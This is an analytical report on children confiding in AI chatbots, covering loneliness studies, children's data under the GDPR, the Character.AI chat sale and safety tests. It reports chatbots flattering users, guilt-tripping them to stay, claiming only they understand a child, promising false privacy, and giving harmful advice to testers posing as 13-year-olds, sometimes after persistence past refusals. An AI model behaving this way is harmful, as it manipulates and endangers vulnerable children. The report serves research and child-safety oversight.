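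Many chatbots can remember details from earlier conversations, so a child doesn't have to explain a problem with a friend again. Some also send messages unprompted. After an Internet Matters researcher posing as a child talked about restrictive eating on Character.AI, the chatbot messaged the next day to ask how the user was feeling. *Beyond algorithms* (Vosloo and Aptel, 2025), an article for UNICEF's research office, describes a possible loop in which the more a chatbot has stored about a child, the better it can tailor its replies, and tailored replies draw out more information.

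eSafety's results on timing are consistent with this. Of the children who had talked to ChatGPT about personal things, only 9% had done so from the first time they used it. About a third began after using it a few times and another third after using it a lot. But children would probably open up gradually to a chatbot without a memory too, as they got used to it. It would take a comparison of the same chatbot with its memory on and off to separate the two explanations.

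**Sycophancy.** Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), attributes this to training. Companies ask people which of several replies they prefer, then train the chatbot to produce more replies like those. People often prefer replies that support them, so training also rewards agreement. A child who tells a chatbot about a quarrel and is told that the other person was wrong may well go back to it after the next quarrel.

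There is little evidence that this happens with children. Nagata and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict, but that research did not measure confiding. In eSafety's survey, 62% of users had at some point felt "reassured or proved right", but this could equally refer to a maths answer. In a poll of AI companion users by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), more than a third said their chatbot agreed with them too much.

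Some companion apps try to stop people from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six major apps responded to goodbyes with tactics such as appeals to guilt or hints that the user would miss something. These tactics made people in a general-population sample stay longer. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that other apps reward frequent visits with new features or present the chatbot as needing daily care. Among eSafety's child users, 8% said that an assistant or companion had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop.

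### What the trials found

If lonely people are more likely to use chatbots, chatbot users will be lonelier than others even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning participants' chatbot use at random. Several trials appeared in 2025 and 2026, all with adults or university students.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. This is good evidence that, for instance, switching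 from text to voice does not make much difference within a month. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to the companion app Replika every day or play word games for three weeks. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot, which is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. However, a trial of this size can easily miss a small effect, and three weeks of assigned use is very different from a year of choosing to confide in a chatbot.

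In a third trial, researchers randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with another student they had not chosen, or write in a journal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that loneliness fell most among those who interacted with another student, and that the chatbot reduced it no more than journaling did.

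*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by contrast, found that a companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. The conflict with the student trial may be partly about timing, since a chatbot could relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over several weeks. Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia who worked on the student trial, says studies often find that people feel connected immediately after a chat because that is the easiest thing to test, and that her own earlier work found this too.

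### Lonely children and chatbots: which comes first

Studies that follow the same people over time offer weaker evidence than trials, but they can at least show which change came first. The usual method is a cross-lagged model, which measures two things twice and checks whether each predicts the later value of the other. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, applied it to 3,843 Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13, whom they surveyed in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. Leaving out the controls for age, gender and family status, the model is:

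dependence₂ = *a* × dependence₁ + *b* × depression₁

depression₂ = *c* × depression₁ + *d* × dependence₁

Here 1 stands for spring and 2 for autumn. Dependence is the score on five statements adapted from smartphone-addiction questionnaires, such as one about feeling anxious when unable to use AI. The coefficients *a* and *c* account for children who score high in spring usually scoring high again in autumn.

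Huang and colleagues found *b* = 0.104 and *d* = 0.018. If two children were equally dependent on AI in spring but one was a standard deviation more depressed, that child would on average score about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dependence by autumn. The result for anxiety was similar (0.078). There was no significant effect in the other direction. The p-value for *d* (0.188) implies a 95% range of roughly −0.01 to 0.045, so the data are consistent with at most a small average effect of dependence on depression over those months.

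On this evidence, unhappy adolescents come to depend on AI, but depending on it does not make them much unhappier. Depressed adolescents later reported more use of AI to escape problems or avoid being alone, and adolescents who used it for these reasons became more dependent on it. Using AI for entertainment or information did not have this effect.

The study is a poor guide to today's chatbots, though. Its definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until late November 2022. A voice assistant used to set alarms is unlikely to displace a friend. A third factor could also cause both depression and dependence on AI. A child who was being bullied in spring, for example, might be depressed then and dependent on AI by autumn, without the depression having caused the dependence. Nagata and colleagues conclude from the literature that symptoms more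 consistently precede AI use than follow it. For adolescents, however, they rely on a single longitudinal study, whose findings match this one's, and they call longitudinal evidence on that age group "especially limited".

Newer studies of adults find more evidence that chatbots deepen loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased this use then felt more isolated after another four months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), the study covered 2,149 adults from four English-speaking countries, with an average age of 40, but fewer than half completed all four surveys. The second link is weaker, since it appeared when Folk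 and Dunn measured isolation with a single question but not when they used their broader and more stable measure of social connection. They describe their analysis as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) suggests that chatbots might do harm by displacing human contact, as critics fear. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship had less contact with people, and having less contact predicted lower wellbeing. However, the users who answered the second survey may differ from those who dropped out, and it was not a study of minors. An earlier study of Character.AI users, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), found that people who used chatbots more in general had higher wellbeing, whereas those who used them for companionship had lower wellbeing. The purpose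 of use therefore seems to matter more than the amount.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Replika users' Reddit posts over time with those of similar people. The users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, which presents the findings as causal. But other causes are hard to rule out. The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to them during grief, loneliness or the breakdown of a relationship. Somebody whose partner has just left may install Replika and write sadder posts for the same reason, and choosing similar people for comparison does not fully rule this out.

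A single study can also find signs of both comfort and harm. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study of Chinese students, found that those who felt more supported by chatbots were later more socially anxious (β = 0.161), and that socially anxious students were later lonelier (β = 0.232 between the second and third waves). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.04 towards more loneliness. But each extra point of perceived support also went with a loneliness score 0.07 points lower at the next wave. The students may have felt less lonely because of the chatbot while becoming less comfortable with people.

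A meta-analysis of 21 papers likewise found links in both directions, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. For adults, then, loneliness probably leads to chatbot use and chatbot use to loneliness, with better evidence for the first. For minors, Huang and colleagues' results support the first but provide little evidence about the second, because the technology has changed so much. They do not show that today's chatbots are harmless to children, but nobody has shown that confiding in a chatbot makes the average child lonelier.

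Even less is known about whether chatbots keep children from seeking help. In the Vodafone poll, 14% preferred to take a question to a chatbot, ahead of a friend (10%) or a teacher (3%), but this doesn't show what the children did next. The best experimental result points towards more contact with people. Dunn's group asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have, and had half of them prepare for it with AI. Those participants were more likely to have the conversation than those who used AI for something unrelated. The same might be true of a teenager who has to tell a parent about failing an exam, but this needs testing with teenagers.

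### The case for letting children confide, and the reply

The strongest argument in favour of children confiding in chatbots is that some may otherwise tell nobody, such as those whose parents are the problem or who are still on a waiting list for therapy. Internet Matters' figure of 23% of vulnerable users with no one else to speak to is loosely worded, but it suggests that this group is not tiny. eSafety suggests that sexually diverse teenagers may use companions because they know few people like themselves offline. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse were more dependent on AI. The study looked at only one point in time, but its results fit the idea that some children look to chatbots for the calm, predictable response they don't get at home.

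Chatbots can also help these children in some ways. When an Internet Matters researcher posing as a child asked ChatGPT where to turn for help with restrictive eating, it linked to Childline, the British children's helpline. A 17-year-old boy said a chatbot gave him sensible advice during his exams about breathing exercises and going for walks. Lonely people may gain the most. Among Japanese adults, the link between using AI companions and higher wellbeing was strongest in those who reported high loneliness, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. Vosloo and Aptel, who are otherwise critical, accept that chatbots could provide company for children who lack consistent guidance or struggle with social anxiety.

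Common Sense Media nevertheless recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Its reasons include dangerous advice and sexual role play as well as dependence, so its position doesn't rest entirely on the research on loneliness. The recommendation covers companions, not assistants used for homework. But children also confide in ChatGPT, so a rule for companion apps wouldn't apply to much of what they confide.

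Others object that chatbots may hinder children's development. In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), a researcher named Ha argues that teenagers learn to handle relationships through emotionally charged moments with friends, partners and family. A chatbot that is never hurt or bored gives them little practice. Elly Hanson, a child psychologist who commented on the Vodafone poll, says that children need give-and-take in relationships and that chatbots are already interfering with their social development. Ha's account of how teenagers learn is persuasive, but Hanson's claim about interference goes beyond the poll, which asked children about their chatbot use at one point in time and could not detect a change in their development.

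UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* argues from children's rights. The policy brief compares how six jurisdictions regulated chatbots and companions as of May 2026. UNICEF notes that few jurisdictions have adopted rules specifically for chatbots, and it wants regulators to act before harm occurs. It also published recommendations for companies that develop and deploy chatbots and companions. Vosloo and Aptel take the precautionary argument further, proposing that companies withhold features from children when in doubt, even without proof of harm. The weakness of this proposal is that it treats withholding a chatbot as the safe option, which it may not be for a child who has nobody else.

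Chatbots are hardest to defend when a child has no attentive parent who might notice bad advice or a growing attachment. Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, objects that AI "is not a trusted adult". Dunn takes a position between the two sides, comparing chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace proper food. For children, this would mean judging a chatbot by whether it leads them back to people, as a link to Childline might.

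Another possible compromise is to change the chatbot's manner. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the transparent style gave children similar advice with less emotional closeness, and 29% of parents preferred it, compared with 14% of their children. But the children with the most anxiety and the weakest family relationships tended to prefer the warmer style. If one company adopted the transparent style, these children might move to another company's chatbot.

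## The personal information children give to chatbots

According to eSafety, about a quarter of Australian children have shared something personal or potentially sensitive with a chatbot, and therefore with the company that runs it. Children in the EU have strong legal rights over such information, but they or their parents usually have to find a setting or send a request to use those rights.

### What children have shared

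eSafety showed children who had used an assistant or companion a list of things and asked which of them they had ever uploaded to one or told it.

| What children had shared | Share of users (%) |
|---|---|
| Photos of themselves or friends | 20 |
| Things they hadn't told anyone else, such as secrets | 12 |
| Their birthday | 12 |
| Their school or workplace | 11 |
| Their own full name | 11 |
| Full names of friends or family, their address, their sexuality (asked of teenagers only) | 5–8 each |
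| Any of the above | 37 |
| Any of the above, leaving out names and birthdays | 32 |
| Homework | 53 |
| Things they had made, hobbies, likes and dislikes, wish lists, photos of pets | 22–34 each |

eSafety uses the 32% in its key findings because some children may have given a name or birth date only to register or to prove their age. Since 79% of the children surveyed had used an assistant or companion, the share of all children is 0.79 × 0.32 ≈ 0.25, or about 25 in 100. The same conversion gives about 16 in 100 for photos and 9 in 100 for secrets.

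Most of the 32% had shared a photo. They make up a fifth of all users, which leaves about 12% who had shared something else sensitive but no photo. Many of the photos may be harmless, since half of users had edited an image with AI and a child might upload a selfie just to turn it into a cartoon. But a photo of a friend is also information about someone who may not have agreed to share it.

The list also leaves out health. Many users had asked for health advice, but a child who described panic attacks to ChatGPT would count towards the 32% only if they had also shared something on the list. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many children have revealed something sensitive, because it counts some children for sharing trivial photos and leaves out some who had very private conversations.

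Children shared personal information at about the same rate across age groups, and whether or not they had a disability. Sexually diverse teenagers shared more than their straight peers. 29% had told a chatbot secrets, compared with 10% of straight teenagers, and 26% had told it their sexuality, compared with 5%, though the sexually diverse group was small.

The American figure is lower. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), the full report on Common Sense Media's survey on AI companions, found that 24% of teenagers who used AI companions had shared personal or private information with one, most of them only once or twice. This is about 17% of all the teenagers surveyed (0.72 × 0.24).

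Robb and Mann's question gave a real name, location and secrets as examples, so the closest Australian figure is the 37% that includes names. The remaining gap could easily come from the wording, since Robb and Mann asked one general question and eSafety gave children a list that included photos. A teenager who has uploaded a selfie may not think of it as private information.

### What ChatGPT does with a disclosure

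Suppose a 15-year-old in Belgium tells ChatGPT that she has stopped eating lunch and that nobody knows. OpenAI fairly often changes its rules on what happens next. The rules it published in 2025 and early 2026 predate ChatGPT for Teens, so her default settings may have changed since August.

According to OpenAI's help pages in 2025, ChatGPT keeps a chat in the user's account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then removes the chat from view immediately and from its systems within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. One such legal reason arose in May 2025, when an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. Its duty to keep new chats ended that September.

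Deleting the chat may not remove everything. In 2025 ChatGPT kept its "memories" of a user separately from the chats, so the girl would also have to delete any memory about her eating. A temporary chat would have stayed out of her history and created no memories, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons.

OpenAI also used conversations from personal accounts to train its models by default in 2025. Users could opt out for new conversations by switching off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Even with the setting off, rating a reply with a thumbs up or down could allow OpenAI to train on the whole conversation. The parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 let parents with linked accounts switch off both training and memory for their teenager.

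People may read the message too. According to OpenAI's 2025 help pages, authorised staff and contractors could read conversations to investigate abuse, handle support requests or legal matters, and, unless the user had opted out, improve the models. If the girl has linked her account to a parent's, signs that she might harm herself can also lead to an alert. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a commentary from November 2026, Brinsa explains that a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to contact the parent, who receives a warning but not the conversation. The reviewers may therefore read something she wanted to keep from her parents before her parents know about it.

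When OpenAI announced a test of advertising in the United States in January 2026, it said that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. It also said that it would not show adverts to anyone who had given an age under 18 or whom it predicted to be a minor. A teenager who had claimed to be an adult would therefore be shielded from adverts only if OpenAI correctly predicted that they were a minor.

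### What EU law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to these conversations whatever OpenAI's settings are. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has been responsible for the data of users in the EU since February 2024, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission its lead regulator.

The best-known rule for children, Article 8, applies when an online service offered directly to children relies on consent to use their data. A child can give that consent from the age of 16, but member states may lower the age to as little as 13. The age is 13 in Belgium and Finland, 14 in Austria and Italy, 15 in France, and 16 in Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands. For a younger child, a parent has to consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that one has. The Belgian girl could consent for herself, though she would have needed a parent's consent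 in Germany.

Article 8 of the GDPR applies only when a company relies on consent, which is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. In its European privacy policy of 2025, OpenAI relied mainly on two others, its contract with the user to run ChatGPT and its "legitimate interests" to train models. A company relying on legitimate interests must weigh them against the user's, and the GDPR requires particular attention to those of children. Users can also object, which is the legal basis for refusing to let their data be used for training.

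Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to information about a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation or religion. Companies may not use it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has held since 2022 that information can qualify even if it reveals such a fact only indirectly, so a message about skipping lunch might well be covered.

This rule is difficult to apply to a chatbot. A clinic knows it is about to collect health data and can ask for consent first, but ChatGPT receives the information as soon as the child presses enter, often in the middle of a conversation about something else. The company could ask everyone for explicit consent in advance, but a 13-year-old who agrees while setting up a homework tool can hardly foresee what they will tell it two years later.

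The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR partly makes up for this. It specifically covers data that an online service collected from a child on the basis of consent. According to the recitals, a person can still use the right as an adult, because a child may not have understood the risks. A company can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim. The right works well for a stored chat, but removing what a model has learned from that chat is much harder. In December 2024, Europe's data protection authorities concluded that they would have to judge case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data.

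### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against ChatGPT over children. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. One of its reasons was that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it said the service was for people aged 13 and over. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about a month later, after it began asking users to confirm their age and gave them more information about privacy.

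The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It found that the company had trained its models on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had failed to report a data breach and had no age verification, which could expose children under 13 to unsuitable answers. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed.

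A court in Rome annulled the fine against OpenAI in March 2026, so other authorities cannot cite a penalty from this case when they demand better age checks. The case still led OpenAI to add an age question to ChatGPT in 2023 so that the service could return to Italy. Age was only one part of the case, which was largely about training data and transparency.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A company's promises about data may not last if the company fails. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and would otherwise wind it down.

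The Character.AI assets for sale included conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes chats about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some of them with characters posing as therapists or physicians. Character.AI had linked each chat to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if it had flagged that user.

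Some users had good reason to think these chats were private. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a Character.AI "therapist" that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." But the company's privacy policy, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, allowed it to disclose "certain information" in a sale of its assets. Robb and Mann point out that, as of June 2025, its terms also gave it a perpetual and transferable licence to use what people wrote. They argue that minors cannot meaningfully consent to this. In the EU, such a licence would not cancel a user's right to erasure.

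Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company created one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million. The signed contract required a court order letting the chats move without further consent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI also made promises in the contract about users' privacy, but these lapsed once the sale closed, and the buyer made none for the period afterwards.

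On 23 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia challenged the plan in court. They objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell it. At a minimum, they wanted the court to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from any sale.

Character.AI appears to have conceded part of this. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. It said that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, would transfer, but that adults' chats would, so that adults could keep using their accounts. The company rejected the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer. The court still has to approve the sale, at a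 hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

Excluding minors' accounts would be a real improvement, but it may not cover everything that children wrote. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025. Many of the minors' conversations therefore date from that year or earlier. A user who was 17 then is an adult now, and the announcement mentions only "under-18 users". The attorneys general had asked for a better test, which would protect any chat a person created as a minor. Character.AI also did not say whether it would delete the data it holds back. Its AI models are part of the sale, and Jones argues that the court should first establish whether the company had the right to use the data behind them.

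What happened in the American case would not necessarily happen to a European child's chats with ChatGPT, because OpenAI is not bankrupt and the GDPR would bind a buyer as well as a seller. But OpenAI's privacy policy in 2025 allowed it to transfer personal data in a bankruptcy or a sale of the business, so a child's information is safest if the company has already deleted it.

### When protecting children requires more data

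A company needs some idea of which users are minors before it can treat them differently. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and how they use ChatGPT. Adults whom it mistakes for minors can correct the error by sending a selfie or, in some countries, an identity document to Persona, a verification company. OpenAI therefore analyses everyone's behaviour to find the children, and some adults have to hand over very sensitive data to regain normal access.

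Such data can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that attackers had broken into a supplier's systems and may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal decisions about their age.

Parental alerts have a similar drawback. To warn a parent, OpenAI has to link the parent's account to the teenager's, scan the teenager's conversations for signs of distress and have a person review what the software finds. Even a false alarm can leave a record that someone once considered the child a suicide risk. A company that flags vulnerable users also creates a list of them, and that list can end up in a bankruptcy sale, as the Character.AI risk scores did.

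Collecting less data can also put children's privacy at risk. Character.AI can exclude minors' accounts from a sale of chats only if it knows which accounts are theirs, so the chats of a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult may be sold. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation, which allows companies to collect only the data they need for a purpose, suggests a compromise. An age check can confirm whether a user is over 18 without passing on a name or birth date, and the company can then delete the evidence. It is harder to limit the information in alerts, because they are useful only if they reveal what the child wanted to keep private.

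## Harmful replies: what children report and what tests found

A fifth of Australian children who use chatbots report a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction with one. In a 2025 test, researchers posing as 13-year-olds got harmful answers from ChatGPT to three quarters of their questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. These figures are compatible because a survey counts children who remember an experience and choose to report it, while a test shows what a chatbot writes in response to particular questions. Regulators and courts can also make companies disclose which safeguards they had, and a lawsuit can reveal what a chatbot wrote to a real child, but neither kind of evidence shows how often children come to harm.

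### What children report

eSafety gave children who had used an assistant or companion a list of bad experiences and asked whether any had ever happened to them. Since 79% of the children surveyed were users, the 20% who named at least one make up 0.79 × 0.20 ≈ 0.16 of all children, or about 16 in 100. The right-hand column below applies the same conversion to each type.

| What an assistant or companion had done | Share of users (%) | Share of all children surveyed (%) |
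|---|---|---|
| Tried to control the child | 13 | 10 |
| Said mean, offensive or unfair things about a group of people | 9 | 7 |
| Given harmful advice | 6 | 5 |
| Bullied the child or treated them hatefully | 6 | 5 |
| Shared nude images or sexual content (teenagers only) | 7 | 6 |
| Any of these | 20 | 16 |

The types add up to far more than 20%, so many of these children had experienced several. Control is the largest and most loosely defined group. More than half of the children in this group said a chatbot had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, but a child might say this of an assistant that ends every answer by offering to do more. Other items in the group are more worrying. Among users, 5% said a chatbot had suggested that only it really understood them, 4% that they wouldn't be okay without it, and 3% that it was jealous of their friends or family.

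Of the replies children report, harmful advice is the closest to what the tests check for. Four per cent of users, or about 3 in 100 of all children, had been told that it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. The same share of users had been told that it was okay to do something that might upset or hurt someone else. eSafety does not know whether the teenagers had asked for the sexual content.

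Children reported harmful interactions at similar rates across ages and whether or not they had a disability. Sexually diverse teenagers reported them more often than straight teenagers (31% against 16%), though the sexually diverse group was small.

eSafety does not split these results by product, but its other figures show that companions can't be the whole explanation. Companion users were 8% of all children, or about a tenth of users. Even if every one of them had reported a harmful interaction, roughly half of the 20% would still have to be children who had used only assistants.

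The 20% figure could be too high or too low. Children may report something trivial, or they may forget a harmful reply or not recognise it as harmful. For example, a girl who asks for a drastic diet and gets one may remember the answer as helpful, and no survey of this kind would count her.

In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, about a third of American users of AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. The closest Australian figure is much lower, with 14% having ever felt unsafe or uncomfortable, but it includes children who had used only assistants. Discomfort is also a weak sign of harm, because a teenager might feel uncomfortable about an over-familiar compliment.

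Companies probably hear about few of these experiences. Only 32% of the Australian users knew of a way to report content on any of the tools they had used. Among those who had experienced a harmful interaction, only half did.

### The "Fake Friend" test

The best-known test of ChatGPT with simulated teenagers is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025). The researchers ran it in July 2025 on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

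The researchers opened three accounts with a stated age of 13. They posed as a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Each persona had 20 prompts and up to two hours with ChatGPT. Of the 60 prompts, 45 led to a harmful reply, and two of the three personas received one within two minutes.

The researchers then sent each prompt 20 times through ChatGPT's API, the interface for software developers, and got 1,200 replies. They labelled 638 (53%) as harmful. A reply counted as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it came with a warning. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

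This is a sensible procedure, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of people who work for a campaign group. The Associated Press provided a partial check by reviewing more than three hours of the conversations. It found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour and often shared a crisis hotline, but then gave detailed, personalised plans (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*).

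The 53% looks more precise than it is because it comes from so many replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports that 36 of the 60 prompts produced at least one harmful reply through the API. Of the 720 replies to those prompts, 638 were harmful, or about 89%, and the other 24 prompts produced no harmful replies in 480 attempts. ChatGPT answered most prompts in nearly the same way each time, so the result depends mainly on which 60 the researchers chose. Some asked for plainly dangerous instructions, while others, such as whether steroids make people taller, have answers on many health websites. The rate could have been 20% with a milder list or 80% with a harsher one.

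The API figure is also weak evidence of how ChatGPT treated children in particular, because those requests did not come from the 13-year-olds' accounts. The conversations are better evidence. A single conversation drew harmful replies to more prompts (45) than 20 isolated attempts did (36). The Center suggests that hidden instructions in the ChatGPT app may have made it more compliant. Another likely reason is that the researchers persisted after refusals in the conversations, for instance by saying that the request was for a presentation.

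OpenAI did not directly address the findings, according to O'Brien and Ortutay. It said it was still refining how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations, and that some conversations start out harmless but become more sensitive.

### Why a rate per prompt is not a rate per child

It would be a mistake to read the 53% as meaning that half of the children who use ChatGPT receive harmful replies. Every prompt in the test was about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, and most children's questions are about schoolwork. To get from a rate per prompt to a rate per child, one also has to know how many children ask such questions, and how often. If a share *q* of children ask *k* questions of this kind each, and each reply has an independent chance *p* of being harmful, then

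share of children who receive a harmful reply = *q* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

Suppose that 2% of child users ask three such questions in a month. With *p* = 0.53, the share who get at least one harmful reply is 0.02 × (1 − 0.47³) ≈ 0.018, or about 18 children in 1,000. This assumes that replies are independent, but in the test the same question tended to get the same kind of answer. If each child repeated one question and got the same answer every time, the share would be 0.02 × 0.53 ≈ 0.011, or about 11 in 1,000.

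The 2% and the three questions are invented, because nobody outside the companies has measured them for children. A low overall rate of harmful replies would still be little comfort, because in this calculation more than half of the children in the 2% receive one, and they are likely to include the most vulnerable. Tests can show what a chatbot is likely to tell a child in danger, but not how many children are in danger.

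### Later tests

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with an approach it calls "safe completions", in which the model tries to give as much of an answer as is safe instead of simply refusing. The Center tested it with 120 prompts. According to Futurism, GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 63 of them, again 53%. Kaun (2026), the Center's head of public affairs, gives GPT-4o's rate in the comparison as 43%. Her slides attribute the 43% to *Fake Friend*, whose published result was 53%, so the two tests are easy to confuse.

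It is not clear that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o answered the same 120 prompts, its 43% is about 52 harmful replies, 11 fewer than GPT-5, and that difference could be chance. Safe completions may also score worse than refusals, because the Center's rules can count a partial answer as harmful. But the change in follow-up suggestions is too large to be chance. GPT-4o offered to continue in 9% of its replies and GPT-5 in 99%, so a child who got a harmful reply from GPT-5 would almost always be invited to ask for more.

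In another test, described in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate used an EU account to pose as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. In September 2025 they held two conversations with GPT-5, about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported the 20 most harmful replies through OpenAI's form for EU users. Two weeks later, OpenAI had answered one report, without indicating which. Because the researchers selected the worst replies, the test does not measure how often replies were harmful, but it shows that the reporting system failed a user who appeared to be a child.

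OpenAI's own tests suggest rapid improvement soon afterwards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with one from October, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 for conversations about mental health, from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and from 0.874 to 0.933 for users who expressed an intention to harm themselves. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic, a caution that also applies to its critics' percentages.

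Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT after that update, along with Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Common Sense Media's researchers and psychiatrists at Stanford used teenagers' accounts where these existed, with ChatGPT's parental controls switched on. They tried single messages and long conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually. All four chatbots had become much better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but in long conversations they often missed signs of other conditions, including eating disorders, mania and psychosis.

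The last two are awkward for OpenAI, because its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the company's work on severe mental illness began with psychosis and mania. OpenAI and Common Sense Media may both have measured correctly, since recognising a crisis in a test set is easier than noticing one that unfolds over dozens of messages. Common Sense Media does not report how often each chatbot failed, so its findings can't be compared with OpenAI's scores. It also left out parental alerts and did not study whether teenagers followed the advice. Two of the companies told Education Week (2025) that the assessment had overlooked their protections. Meta said it had introduced important updates after the tests.

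The newer tests cover more products. For *Killer Apps*, published in 2026, the Center posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots for help planning a violent attack. Kaun reports that eight helped in more than half of the tests, and that Claude did best, refusing once it detected violent intent. KORA, a project that measures how safe AI models are for children, tested 32 models across 25 types of risk. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. That average weights obscure and popular models equally, so it is a poor guide to what most children encounter.

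Google's search engine, which is in the same DSA tier as ChatGPT, has similar problems. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search Poses Unacceptable Risk to Kids* (2026) found that the AI answers built into Google Search repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis, and parents and schools cannot turn these answers off.

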